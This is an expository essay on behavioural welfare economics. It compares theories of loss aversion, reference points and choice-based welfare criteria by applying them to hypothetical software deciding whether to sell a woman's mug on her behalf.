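Sugden doesn't rank outcomes on people's behalf, so he needs another way to tell when they are better off. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, explains that Sugden's Opportunity Criterion counts a person's welfare as higher whenever she can choose everything she could choose before and something else as well. It can be applied without knowing her preferences. An offer of $6 for the mug that the woman is free to refuse meets the criterion, because before the offer she could only keep the mug, and now she can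 keep it or sell it. If the software refuses the offer without telling her, it takes the new option away, even if she would have refused too.

This is a good argument for passing the offer on to her, but it doesn't help when the buyer wants an answer before the software can reach her. The software must then leave her with either the mug or the $6, neither of which includes the other, and as Thoma notes, Sugden gives no method for ranking such cases. The closest thing to his approach would be to ask her in advance what the software should do when it can't reach her.

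Thoma thinks economists can keep ranking outcomes despite Sugden's criticisms. She starts from the ideal of deferring to people's own views about what is good for them, which she says most economists share. Some accept it because they believe that people's attitudes determine what is good for them, or are the best evidence of it. Others accept it out of respect for people's autonomy, even when people are wrong about what is good for them.

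We can defer to people's views without deferring to every choice they make. In Thoma's account, a customer in a cafeteria wants food that is tasty, healthy and cheap. She has no ranking of all the snacks when she arrives, and weighs these desires against each other only when she has to choose. Her choice can then be a mistake by her own standards. Thoma imagines a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who passes over a mince pie because she doesn't know that it is sweet and contains no meat. We know what she got wrong, so we can disregard the choice.

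Thoma wants a high standard of proof for such verdicts, and the woman's refusal falls far short of it because she knows what the mug is and what $6 will buy. But her choices at the stall are equally free of factual error, so Thoma's argument counts against calling either price a mistake. It shows that the software lacks the evidence to call the $8 a mistake, which is weaker than showing that the sale would be bad for her.

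At the end of her paper, Thoma asks why, if respect for people's autonomy requires us to defer to them when they are wrong about what is good for them, we shouldn't also defer when they choose the wrong means to their own ends. Someone who thinks we should defer in both cases might have to leave the mug in the kitchen even after proving that the $8 price was an error.

### Expectations as the reference point

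None of these arguments gives a rule for how much a loss should count or for when giving something up is a loss. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) provide both in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*. Their model adds gain-loss utility to ordinary utility, as Ericson and Fuster's formula does, and defines a person's reference point as what she recently expected to happen, not what she currently owns.

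Expectations explain some reactions that ownership can't. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, although he is richer than he was. Someone who expected a painful dental procedure and learns she won't need it may feel a gain, even though she owns nothing new.

We can apply the model to the mug using the earlier values of 4 for its use, 1 for η (the importance of gains and losses) and 3 for λ (how much losses count relative to gains). She judges gains and losses of mugs separately from those of money, so an unexpected gain of $6 doesn't cancel an unexpected loss of a mug.

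Suppose she expects to keep the mug. If she does, her utility is 4, with nothing to add or subtract because nothing surprised her. If she sells it at a price of *p* dollars, she gets *p*, plus another *p* for the pleasure of unexpected money, minus 3 × 4 for the unexpected loss of the mug. That comes to 2*p* − 12, which is at least 4 only if the price is at least

4 × (1 + 3) / (1 + 1) = 8.

Now suppose she expects to sell at *p*. If she goes through with it, her utility is *p*. If she backs out, she gets 4 for the mug, plus another 4 because she hadn't expected to have it, minus 3*p* for the money she had counted on. That comes to 8 − 3*p*, so she sells at any price of at least

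4 × (1 + 1) / (1 + 3) = 2.

With an offer of $6, her utility depends on both what she expected and what she does:

| What she expected | Utility if she keeps the mug | Utility if she sells for $6 |
|---|---|---|
| To keep the mug | 4 | 0 |
| To sell it for $6 | −10 | 6 |

In each row she does best by doing what she expected to do. Kőszegi and Rabin call such a plan a personal equilibrium, which *Expectations-Based Reference Points* (Sarver 2024) describes as a plan "you will actually follow". At prices between $2 and $8, keeping the mug and selling it are both personal equilibria. A personal equilibrium can still be a bad plan. If she expects to sell for $3, she will, even though she would have been happier expecting to keep the mug and keeping it.

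A person who can choose her plan beforehand should pick the best of those she will follow, which Kőszegi and Rabin call the preferred personal equilibrium. At $6 she should plan to sell, which gives her 6 instead of 4. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that when a person can foresee a choice among riskless outcomes, her best plan is the one with the highest ordinary value, because she feels no gain or loss if she does exactly what she planned. She should therefore plan to sell the mug at any price above $4.

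### Surprise offers and expected ones

Even with the pain of loss given full weight, the woman in the model does better to sell the mug for $6 if she knows about the offer in advance, because a planned sale doesn't hurt. Someone who respects her loss weight would then give her the same advice as someone who removes it, so counting the pain of loss doesn't by itself favour keeping the mug.

They differ on an offer that takes her by surprise. If she expected to drink from the mug tomorrow and the software sells it today, she ends up with a utility of 0 instead of 4. Debiasing was supposed to raise her utility by 2, but if the model describes her welfare correctly, her utility falls by 4.

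Many offers are neither certain nor a complete surprise. Suppose she thinks that there is a chance *q* that a buyer will offer $6, and she plans to sell if he does. She now has mixed expectations, and whatever happens will partly disappoint her. If the buyer comes, she loses a mug that she might have kept, and if he doesn't, she misses money that she might have had. Applying Kőszegi and Rabin's formula, the expected utility of this plan is

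4 + 2*q* − 20*q*(1 − *q*).

The 2*q* is the ordinary benefit of selling, and the last term subtracts the disappointments. Selling when she might have kept the mug feels like a gain of 6 and a loss of 12, a net −6. Keeping it when she might have sold feels like a gain of 4 and a loss of 18, a net −14. Together these account for the 20 in that term. Planning to keep the mug whatever happens gives her 4, so planning to sell is better only if the chance of an offer is above 90 percent. At an even chance, planning to sell is worth 0, and she would be much better off planning to keep the mug.

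These results depend on what counts as a surprise, and applying the model to that question takes judgement. Kőszegi and Rabin define surprise relative to the expectations a person has held since she first focused on the decision. Someone who considers buying shoes only when she sees them in a shop, with the price on them, can form her plan on the spot. By the same reasoning, the woman might read the buyer's message, decide to sell and feel no loss. But Kőszegi and Rabin also say that feelings lag behind beliefs. A person who learns five minutes beforehand that she won't receive a long-expected $100 will still feel the loss when the time comes. An offer that stays open for a week is therefore much closer to an expected one than an offer that expires in a minute. This also means that the software could change what is best for her just by telling her about an offer early.

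### Where this differs from giving things up as intended

Kőszegi and Rabin agree with Novemsky and Kahneman that people don't feel planned spending or planned sales as losses. But they think these cases limit only the endowment effect, not loss aversion, because people who trade can still feel losses when their plans fail. A merchant who misses a sale feels she has lost money, and a shopper who comes home without the shoes feels she has lost shoes.

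Suppose the woman at the stall was sure of selling a mug for $6, but the day's only customer offers $3. Without loss aversion about her stock or her takings, she refuses, because the mug is worth $4 to her at home. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, she accepts. Taking the $3 leaves her $3 short of what she expected, for a utility of 3 − 9 = −6. Going home with the mug leaves her $6 short, for a utility of 4 + 4 − 18 = −10.

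The model also makes her price depend on whether she expects to sell the mug, not on her purpose in holding it. If she expects no more customers that day and so expects to take the mug home, the model predicts that she would want $8 for it, even though it is still stock. Her rule of selling anything at the stall for more than $4 fits the model only if she foresees the offers and plans for them.

Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that List's experienced traders swapped readily because they had come to expect to part with things they had just acquired. If so, the traders hadn't corrected an error. Such explanations are hard to test because experiments need about ten times as many participants as usual to detect the average effects of Kőszegi and Rabin's model, according to *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes*.

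Even if feelings of loss are fully part of a person's welfare, her choices may not be the best guide to it. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a shopper who wants a pair of shoes that are equally likely to be free or to cost half of what they are worth to her. She knows she will take them if they are free, so she begins to count on having them, and then she buys them even at half price because she can't bear to leave without them. If her aversion to losses is strong enough, the pain of paying when she might have paid nothing leaves her worse off than if the shop had been closed. An adviser who cared about her feelings might therefore have told her to stay at home, even though she makes no mistake.

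Kőszegi and Rabin also think people probably make some mistakes. People often judge one decision in isolation, and so overlook gains elsewhere that would offset a loss. They may also underestimate how quickly they will get used to being without something. If the woman would stop missing her mug by the weekend, she asked for $8 because she expected far more pain than the sale would cause her.

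## Following choices without deciding which are right

Anyone who corrects or respects the woman's loss weight has to say what her choices reveal about her. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a way to judge what is better for people without answering that question. They follow a person's choices where the choices agree and draw no conclusion where they conflict. They suggest that choices deserve this respect "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". Software built on their method wouldn't have to decide which of the two models that fit the woman's choices is true.

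### Ranking a mug against money

In Bernheim and Rangel's framework, a choice situation consists of a set of options and an *ancillary condition*, which is a feature of the situation that may change what a person chooses but doesn't count when someone else judges how good the outcome is for her. Examples are when she chooses, how the options are presented, and an arbitrary number she has just seen. The *welfare-relevant domain* is the set of choice situations we take guidance from. It can include every choice she makes or leave some out, such as those between options she has misread.

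An option *x* is *unambiguously chosen* over *y* if she never chooses *y* in any situation in the domain where *x* is available. Bernheim and Rangel count *x* as better for her than *y* exactly when this condition holds.

Suppose that the woman's purpose in holding the mug, to use it or to trade it, is an ancillary condition, and that all her choices count. The software can then compare the mug with any sum of money:

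- Above $8, she takes the money both in the kitchen and at the stall, so the money is better for her.
- Below $4, she keeps the mug in both places, so the mug is better.
- Between $4 and $8, she keeps the mug in the kitchen and sells it at the stall, so neither is better.

At $6, the software gets no ranking, because the method ranks one option above another only when her choices in the kitchen and at the stall agree. Bernheim and Rangel don't assume that she has two selves.

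Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, applies the method to a man with two football tickets, whose lowest selling price varies between $50 and $60 from one frame to another. Bernheim concludes that having and using the tickets is worth between $50 and $60 to him. By the same reasoning, the mug is worth between $4 and $8 to the woman. Selling it for $9 would gain her between $1 and $5, while selling it for $6 could leave her anywhere from $2 worse off to $2 better off.

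The lack of a ranking doesn't mean the mug and $6 are equally good. The method doesn't rank the mug against $5 or $7 either, and if these were all ties, $5 would be as good as $7. So the software can't treat the decision as a tie that a few extra cents would break. If the buyer raises his offer from $6 to $6.50, the method still doesn't rank the mug against the money.

The range would be narrower if the woman cared less about losses. With a loss weight of 1.05, it would run from $4 to $4.20, and the software would rarely get an offer inside it. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that their criterion approaches the standard one as conflicts between choices shrink, so economists can safely ignore small inconsistencies. But a loss weight of 2 makes the range as wide as the mug's value in use.

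### Why the rankings never form a circle

If a method ranked options in a circle, there would be no best option for the software to pick. Bernheim and Rangel show that their method can't do this. Suppose *x* is unambiguously chosen over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *z* over *x*. If a person is offered all three, she can't choose *y* because *x* is available, *z* because *y* is available, or *x* because *z* is available. But she has to choose something, so there can be no such circle. The same argument works for any number of options, provided the domain includes a situation where she can choose among all of them.

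Maurice's circle of home, Rome and mountaineering only looks like a counterexample, because he must choose something when all three are available. If he stays at home, he has chosen home while mountaineering was available, so mountaineering is no longer unambiguously chosen over home and there is no longer a circle.

Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein independently developed a similar framework in *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (2008), where *A* is the set of options and *f* is the frame, their word for an ancillary condition. As Bernheim and Rangel describe it, their relation ranks *x* above *y* if the person picks *x* from that pair in every frame. This gives the same answers as Bernheim and Rangel's method when the woman chooses only between a mug and a sum of money. The two methods differ for Maurice because Salant and Rubinstein's relation is based only on choices from pairs. It leaves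 out what he picks when he has all three options, so its ranking is still circular.

Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other criterion can rank more options without overruling some of the person's choices. A criterion overrules a choice if it implies that she could have done better than the option she picked in a situation that counts. A criterion that ranks nothing overrules no choices, but it is useless. If a criterion ranks *x* above *y* where Bernheim and Rangel's doesn't, there must be a situation that counts in which she picks *y* although *x* is available, and the criterion overrules that choice. In the woman's case, ranking $6 above the mug overrules her choice in the kitchen, and ranking the mug above $6 overrules her choice at the stall.

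### Whether her purpose is part of the outcome

The range from $4 to $8 depends on treating the woman's purpose as an ancillary condition, which means it doesn't count. But then her refusals in the kitchen are evidence about the stall too, and the software gets no ranking in either place, even though she sells stock at the stall for $6 without hesitation. The designers could avoid this by treating a mug she uses and a mug she means to sell as different things, or by leaving some of her choices out of the domain.

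| How the designers treat her purpose and her choices | $6 for the kitchen mug | $6 for a mug at the stall |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose is ancillary; all choices count | No ranking | No ranking |
| Purpose is part of the outcome; all choices count | Keep | Sell |
| Purpose is ancillary; kitchen refusals don't count | Sell | Sell |
| Purpose is ancillary; only kitchen choices count | Keep | Keep |

The designers can therefore respect the loss weight by making her purpose part of the outcome, or correct it by leaving out her kitchen refusals. Bernheim and Rangel say that their tools work wherever an analyst draws the line between outcomes and ancillary conditions, and that the tools help people find the source of their disagreement. Both claims hold here, but the designers still need to know where to draw the line.

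Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else takes over the decision. Features of what the person will experience stay the same, so they can be part of the outcome. If a planner has to give a driver a red car or a green one, he can ask which she would choose, because the colour means the same to her whoever picks the car. Features of the act of choosing don't stay the same, because someone else is now choosing. If the outcome were "a red car that she chose herself", the planner couldn't provide it, and he couldn't use her choices to decide between the cars he can provide. To use her choices as a guide, he has to leave such features out of the outcome and treat them as ancillary.

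When the software sells a mug for the woman, it is in the planner's position. Some of the reasons for her $8 price still apply, since she will reach for the mug tomorrow morning and find it gone, whoever accepted the offer. Other reasons no longer apply, such as any dislike of being the one who lets the mug go, though she may resent that nobody asked her.

Her intention to trade is part of both her experience and her choosing. She set out her stock to be sold, so she feels no loss when it goes, whether she or the software makes the sale, which suggests that the intention is a feature of her experience. But it is also a plan about what she will choose, and it affects the price she sets. Handing her sales to the software may change that plan. Once she knows that the software could sell any mug in the house, she can no longer be sure of keeping the one in the kitchen. If her reference point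 is what she expects, as Kőszegi and Rabin propose, delegating the decision changes how much a sale would hurt. Here we can't change the chooser while holding the experience fixed, which the test assumes we can do.

One might try to divide the extra $4 into a part for missing the mug and a part for the act of letting it go. Suppose missing the mug accounts for $3. If the software treats only that part as a feature of the outcome, it would put the kitchen mug's value between $7 and $8 and would refuse $6. If missing the mug accounts for only $1, the range is $5 to $8, which includes $6, so the software could not rank the mug against the offer.

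We can't tell from her refusals how the $4 divides. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) explains why with the example of a man who splits a prize equally with a partner because he would feel guilty if he took it all. He might be happier if someone else gave him the whole prize, since he would have the money without the guilt. But he can't reveal this by choosing, because if he chose to let someone else give him everything, he would be responsible and feel guilty. Similarly, the woman might turn down every offer of $6 and still be better off if the software sold the mug without asking her.

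Bernheim and Rangel do list labelling an option the "status quo" among their typical ancillary conditions, which seems to count against the woman's $8 price. That classification fits the students in the mug markets, who had only just received their mugs. It fits less well if the woman has drunk from hers every morning for years, because then the status quo is more than a label. In that case her situation is closer to hunger, which they treat as relevant to how good an outcome is.

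In his 2016 paper, Bernheim recommends assuming that people don't care about the conditions under which they choose, except when those conditions affect what they get. His example is a man who orders a sandwich or a salad for next week's lunch depending on whether he is hungry when he orders. If the man cares only about what he eats, someone else can order for him by asking what he would choose. If he also cares about when and how he orders, someone else can't use his own orders to decide what to order for him.

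This is a sensible way to make the method usable, but it isn't evidence that the woman doesn't care. Bernheim would also let analysts ask people which features of a situation matter to them. He thinks this is less troublesome than asking how happy they are, since the analyst only needs to learn whether they care about a feature, not how much.

### Choices based on a misunderstanding

By 2016, Bernheim had changed some of his earlier views. He kept the unambiguous choice relation but now defended it by arguing that people are the best judges of their own well-being when they understand their options. He distinguished *direct judgements*, about outcomes that people care about for their own sake, from *indirect judgements*, about things that lead to those outcomes.

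Suppose Norma has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears. She looked inside both boxes earlier, but now wrongly remembers bananas in the yellow one, so she takes it. Her indirect judgement about the boxes is wrong, even though her direct judgement about fruit is fine.

Bernheim defines a choice as a mistake if the person misunderstands her options or their consequences, despite having the information, and would choose differently if she understood them. Both conditions are necessary because people sometimes make the right choice for the wrong reason. If Norma had liked pears best, taking the yellow box would not have been a mistake.

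In Bernheim's method, the analyst first selects the choices that merit deference, leaving out those that rest on a misunderstanding, and then applies the unambiguous choice relation to those selected. He shows that, for the selected choices, only this relation meets three requirements: it contains no cycles, it ranks *x* above *y* whenever the person never chooses *y* with *x* available, and it never implies that she could have improved on a choice that merits deference.

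His example of how to select choices comes from research on financial education. One asset is a $10 investment that grows by 6 percent a day for 15 days, and another pays $24 after 15 days. They are worth almost the same, because $10 × 1.06¹⁵ is about $23.97. A man's willingness to pay different prices for them doesn't by itself prove a mistake, but if he also fails a test on compound interest, the analyst has grounds to set aside his choices about the growing investment and keep his choices about the $24.

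The woman would pass any such test, and her two prices alone don't show that she is mistaken in the kitchen. Bernheim makes this point against a study by Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft, who found that shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax. The researchers treated purchases made without the tax on the tag as mistakes, but their survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. Bernheim thinks the tags could instead have changed what shoppers paid attention to.

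In his view, people often have no settled preferences and weigh things afresh each time they choose. The woman may think of tomorrow's coffee when she is in the kitchen and of the day's takings when she is at the stall. He can also answer Infante and colleagues' complaint about the inner rational agent, because his method doesn't need one.

The $8 price would count as a mistake in some cases. She might have forgotten that she has a better mug in the cupboard, or she might expect to miss this one for months when she would get over it in days (we would need evidence about feelings to know whether people misjudge losses this way). Bernheim counts wrong predictions about feelings as misunderstandings, such as when people choose where to live without realising how they will feel about a long commute. The calculation errors that Oprea found in people's valuations of lotteries would also count as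 mistakes.

Regret alone doesn't show that a choice was a mistake. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had taken the apples, she may simply have changed her mind. But if she says she thought there were bananas inside, she has identified a mistake. So if the woman sells her mug and then wants it back, or keeps it and wishes she had taken the money, the software needs to find out what, if anything, she had got wrong.

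If there is no misunderstanding to find, the designers might look for another way to choose between her two prices. Bernheim and Rangel discuss several and find problems with each:

- They could ask her which of her choices to follow. But her answer would be one more choice, and it might depend on whether they asked her in the kitchen or at the stall. Giving it more authority than her other choices would need a justification of its own.
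- They could follow whatever she does most often. She may sell hundreds of mugs at the stall for every offer she refuses at home, but that reflects her trade and not the quality of her judgement. People may also judge best in conditions that seldom occur.
- They could keep the choices that are consistent with one another and ignore isolated exceptions. But her choices in the kitchen are consistent with one another, and so are her choices at the stall.

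### What the method leaves open

The most obvious complaint is that the method gives no guidance where people most need it. If offers for the mug were spread evenly between nothing and $12, the software would get no ranking for a third of them. It would get one only when the woman's two prices led to the same decision, and in those cases people who want to correct her loss weight would already agree with people who want to respect it.

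Bernheim replies that an analyst who can't rank two options should admit it and return to the first step to look for evidence that would exclude some choices. He also reports that the method can give precise answers even when choices conflict badly. He and two colleagues studied American workers who tended to keep their employer's default pension contribution rate. The workers behaved as if changing the rate were extremely burdensome, yet most explanations imply that this burden would look tiny in some other frame.

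The choice of frame made surprisingly little difference to conclusions about the best default. The cost of changing their rate matters only for workers who do change it, and it appeared to be much lower for them than for the others. This reasoning does not help with the mug, because the two frames give opposite answers about a single sale.

Bernheim says that a missing ranking reflects the limits of our knowledge. That fits the case where the woman has misjudged something and we haven't yet found out what. It fits less well with his own view that people weigh things afresh in each situation. If they do, there may be no further fact about whether she is better off with the mug or with $6. An article on an LSE blog argues that people may trade off what matters to them in different but equally permissible ways on different occasions. In that case, more evidence wouldn't narrow the range, and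 the designers would need some other basis for acting, such as giving each of the two verdicts a weight.

*In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms of the field and identifies limitations of his alternative, the Opportunity Criterion. Bernheim's approach has an advantage when the software has to answer a $9 offer on the woman's behalf. Sugden's criterion does not rank the mug against the money, while the unambiguous choice relation ranks the $9 higher because she would take it in both places.

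A more serious objection is that the selection step contains a value judgement. Bernheim counts only misunderstandings as mistakes, so the woman's loss weight can't be an error in itself, however large it is. Someone who thinks the way she frames a sale has no bearing on her welfare will reject that definition. Bernheim replies that analysts who weigh her experiences differently have no objective basis for putting their own judgement above hers. That is a good reason for caution, but it is also a moral view about who should decide. Bernheim doesn't claim to do without assumptions, but he thinks his two steps at least force analysts to state and defend them.

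Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, argue that everyone working on this problem should be explicit about such values. One value, which they call *normative individualism*, holds that an option can be better for a person only if she would choose it in at least one context, and must be better if she would choose it in every context. This gives the same limits of $4 and $8 and leaves the $6 offer open. To go further, the designers must add another value. *Consumer sovereignty* holds that whatever she chooses in a context is better for her in that context, so the software keeps the kitchen mug and sells the stock. *Normative context-independence* holds that the same option must be better in both places, but doesn't settle which option that is.

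Lecouteux and Mitrouchev want to keep normative individualism while allowing for errors, and they think Bernheim's definition of a mistake leaves too much unclear. For example, it is hard to say whether someone who drinks alcohol despite the medical evidence is making a mistake. They propose a weaker form of consumer sovereignty called *consumer autonomy*. Under it, we can take a person's choice as settling what is better for her only if she knows about the irrelevant features of the situation that influence it. Knowing about them isn't always enough, since people with an addiction may understand exactly what drives them and still be unable to resist.

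The software could apply this idea by showing the woman her record of $8 in the kitchen and $4 at the stall. If the difference surprises her, her past refusals are weaker evidence of what she wants. If she already knew and still wants to keep the mug, the software has a better reason to turn down $6. But consumer autonomy concerns only irrelevant influences, and the designers would still have to decide whether her plan to drink from the mug tomorrow is irrelevant.

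## Judging by how losses feel

The woman's $8 price for her kitchen mug includes $4 for its use and $4 for the loss. The software should turn down the $6 offer if parting with the mug will trouble her as much as losing $4 would, but accept it if she will have forgotten the mug within a few hours.

### Experienced utility

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish two meanings of utility in *Back to Bentham?*. *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in a choice, which economists infer from what people choose. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad the outcome feels when someone lives through it, which is what Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in 1789.

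People's choices may not reflect how the outcomes feel to them. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't care which toaster he uses. A value learner that went by his choices would rate the toasters as equally good for him.

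If experienced utility is the right measure, the woman's loss weight should count as much as losses actually hurt her. Suppose parting with the mug feels as bad as losing $1, not the $4 that her price implies. The software should then sell for anything above $5, which is the mug's $4 value plus $1 for the loss, and the $6 offer leaves her $1 better off. It should refuse $6 only if the loss would feel worse than losing $2. The rule can also raise her price. If parting with the mug would feel as bad as losing $5, the software should hold out for $9, although she would have settled for $8.

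The $1 can't include the pleasure of drinking from the mug, because the mug's use value of $4 already covers that. A neighbour who never owned the mug also goes without that pleasure, so the felt loss is the difference between how the woman feels without the mug and how she would feel if she had never had it.

It also matters how long the feeling lasts. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin start from *instant utility*, which is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment. They make three main assumptions about how moments combine. Adding a neutral period to an experience makes it neither better nor worse, improving a moment never makes the whole worse, and replacing one part with a better part makes the whole better. With some technical conditions, it follows that we can rank experiences by

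∫ *v*(*u*(*t*)) d*t*,

where *u*(*t*) is instant utility at time *t*, and *v* is a function that equals 0 for a neutral feeling and never falls as the feeling improves. In other words, we convert each moment's feeling to a common scale and add up the moments, giving early and late ones the same weight.

If each morning that the woman reaches for the missing mug is as bad as losing 10 cents, ten such mornings are as bad as losing $1, and forty are as bad as losing $4. The software should sell the mug for $6 if she would reach for it on fewer than twenty mornings.

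When people choose between experiences, they often neglect how long each one lasts. In an experiment that Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe, 32 people held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one plus some milder pain, yet 69 percent picked it when asked which they would rather repeat. They seem to have chosen the trial they remembered as less unpleasant, and such memories depend mostly on the worst moment and the end.

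So even people who have just been through both options don't reliably choose the one that feels better. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin suspect that people sometimes make a similar mistake when they trade, judging the trade by the pleasure or pain of getting or giving up a good rather than by what it is like to have it. The woman needs only a minute to hand over the mug, but she could be without it for years. If she based her price on that minute, $8 may be a poor guide to how she will feel for the rest of the month.

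### Whether the pain counts

Unlike Bentham, who thought that only pleasure and pain mattered, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin say that their analysis applies where "a separate value judgment" makes experience a relevant standard, and that this isn't true of every outcome. So even a perfect record of the woman's feelings wouldn't show that the software should go by them.

It's hard to deny that pain is bad for the person who feels it, so if the woman spends a week annoyed about her mug, the sale was bad for her in that way. The claim that the loss is bad for her only because of how it feels is much more controversial. Suppose the software could secretly sell her mug and replace it with an indistinguishable one. She would feel no different, so on Bentham's view she would have lost nothing. But if the mug had been a present from a friend who has since died, she would probably disagree.

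Hausman, the philosopher who defended preference purification, also rejects the idea that welfare is a sum of momentary pleasures. In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* (2010), he argues that economists should not use happiness in place of preferences, because happiness is too ambiguous and the objections to equating it with welfare are too serious.

Bernheim worries that when people are asked how happy they are, they may not combine their feelings the way they would when deciding what is best for them. After the sale, the woman might be pleased with her $6, wistful at breakfast and glad of the space on the shelf. She has to combine these feelings to answer with one number. She may also care about things that aren't feelings.

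These are good reasons not to treat feelings as the whole of welfare, but evidence about feelings still has a narrower use. If the woman refuses $6 because she expects to miss the mug, her prediction may be wrong. Bernheim himself counts wrong predictions about feelings as misunderstandings, so one needn't be a hedonist to correct her. Evidence about feelings matters much less if she refuses simply because she wants to keep that mug.

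We can also learn things from reports of feelings that we can't learn from choices, such as how a person feels about a choice someone else made for her, as in Bernheim's example of the shared prize. The software could sell her mug and then ask how she feels about the sale.

Some pain depends on how a person describes what has happened. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) asked 200 people to imagine arriving at a theatre and finding that they had lost a $10 ticket. Only 46 percent said they would buy another. When 183 people imagined losing a $10 bill on the way to buy a ticket, 88 percent said they would still buy one, although both losses were worth $10.

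Kahneman and Tversky allow that the difference may be reasonable, because paying twice for the same ticket may be more annoying than losing $10 in cash. If that annoyance is a legitimate consideration, someone who loses a ticket can go home without being inconsistent. But people may give the annoyance less weight after thinking it over. They were more willing to replace a lost ticket if they had first considered losing cash, but considering the lost ticket first didn't make them less willing to buy a ticket after losing cash. Comparing the two cases apparently led people to see a lost ticket as lost cash, not the other way round.

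The software could try something similar by asking the woman to imagine that she had neither the mug nor the $6 and could choose one of them. If selling then no longer bothered her, she would have got rid of the pain with almost no effort. But if she still missed the mug at breakfast, the pain would be just as strong even though it depended on how she thought about the sale.

Policy experts have had a similar debate about unfounded fears. In *Trouble in Happyville* (1992), the economist Paul Portney imagined a town of 1,000 adults who all believe that a natural substance in their water may be giving them cancer. The world's best risk assessors tell the environmental director that it is harmless, but he can't convince the residents, and each of them would pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. Portney asks whether the director should build a plant to remove it.

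The legal scholar Matthew Adler argued in *Fear Assessment* (2004) that regulators should count fear and anxiety as costs because they make people's lives worse. One worry is that this rewards anyone who can spread alarm. But the director can count the residents' fear without counting the full $1,000 they would pay. Most of that is presumably what they would pay to avoid cancer. Since the water doesn't cause cancer, the plant can only relieve their worry. If that relief is worth $100 a year to each resident, the director should count $100.

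The same reasoning applies to the mug. If the woman adds $4 to her price to avoid a pain that would really be as bad as losing $1, the software should count only the $1. It has less reason to discount that $1 than the director has to discount the town's fear, because the residents' fear depends on a false belief, while the woman can miss her mug without being wrong about anything. If she were upset because she mistakenly thought the mug had been her grandmother's, the software should correct her before counting her distress.

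### Predicted and felt losses

If losses hurt as much as people expect, judging by experienced utility would leave the woman's price where it is. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, tested whether they do, using small sums of money. In their first study, 54 people either played a gambling game on a computer or watched the computer play it. The players started with $5, and the researchers randomly assigned them to finish $4 up or $4 down. The players then rated their happiness every 30 seconds for two minutes, and the people who watched predicted how they would have felt if they had played.

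The watchers expected losing to change their mood more than winning would. The players who lost were much less unhappy than the watchers had predicted, and the winners were no happier than the losers. Kermer and colleagues took this as evidence that losses affect people more than gains in their predictions but not in their experience. But there were only about 25 players, and a measure that didn't detect a difference in mood between winning $4 and losing $4 is unlikely to show which has the larger effect.

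Their second study is more convincing because the same people made the predictions and experienced the results. Each of 51 students received $5 and then learned that a coin toss would either win them another $5 or cost them $3. In a separate group of 21 people, 16 wouldn't take such a bet. The students predicted how they would feel straight after the toss and ten minutes later, and then reported how they felt at both times.

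The students expected losing $3 to affect them more than winning $5. Those who won felt about as happy as they had predicted, but those who lost felt better than they had predicted, both immediately and ten minutes later. The researchers had asked 27 of the students what they expected to think about. The losers among them had mostly expected to dwell on their disappointment, but many ended up thinking that they had still made $2.

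One might object that the students were gambling with the experimenters' money. Kermer and colleagues reply that people quickly come to regard what they have received as their own, as the mug experiments show, and that the students did expect the loss to hurt. They grant that the $5 made a loss easy to explain away, but say the students didn't foresee how readily they would do so. The woman would also have a consolation, the $6 that she didn't have before.

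Kermer and colleagues accept that some losses do hurt more than equal gains please. They think people overestimate how much even those losses will hurt, and they cite studies of people who had lost a job or received unwelcome results from a pregnancy test. They add that experience doesn't always correct the error, because people often don't notice how they talk themselves into feeling better and may not remember how they felt last time. Someone who suffers many similar losses in a short time has a better chance of learning. That would fit List's experienced traders, who may have learned that parting with things bothers them less than they had feared.

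Liang (2008) tested these ideas on Chinese participants for a master's thesis at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They also overestimated how strongly they would react to winning and losing, but this time the gap between prediction and experience was statistically significant only for wins. If people exaggerate the pleasure of winning more than the pain of losing, correcting their predictions would make losses more important relative to gains.

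Liang's other experiment casts doubt on whether people choose by comparing predicted feelings. If they did, they would accept a gamble when they expected winning to affect them more than losing, and otherwise refuse it. Liang's participants didn't follow this pattern. Those who were less loss averse expected both winning and losing to affect them less, and they were more willing to gamble. If people don't choose by comparing predicted feelings, then errors in those predictions don't show that their choices are mistaken. The woman may be wrong about how much she will miss her mug and still have another reason for asking $8.

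Merkle (2020), in *Financial Loss Aversion Illusion*, studied people's own investments rather than laboratory games. He surveyed clients of a British stockbroker every three months between 2008 and 2010, when share prices swung widely. Of the 19,251 investors he invited, 617 took part in at least one of the nine rounds. They rated the return they expected over the next three months and the return they thought they had made over the last three, on a seven-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They also gave both returns as percentages.

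Merkle then calculated how much the ratings changed with each percentage point of return. For expected returns, an extra five points raised the rating by about 0.15 when investors expected a gain, but by about 0.3 when they expected a loss. The ratio of the two effects, the loss weight, was about 2.2. For past returns it was only about 1.2, and in most of his analyses he couldn't rule out that it was 1.

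Investors with safer portfolios seemed to give anticipated losses more weight than other investors did, but they were no more sensitive to losses that had already happened. Merkle suggests that these investors avoided risk because they overestimated how much losses would hurt.

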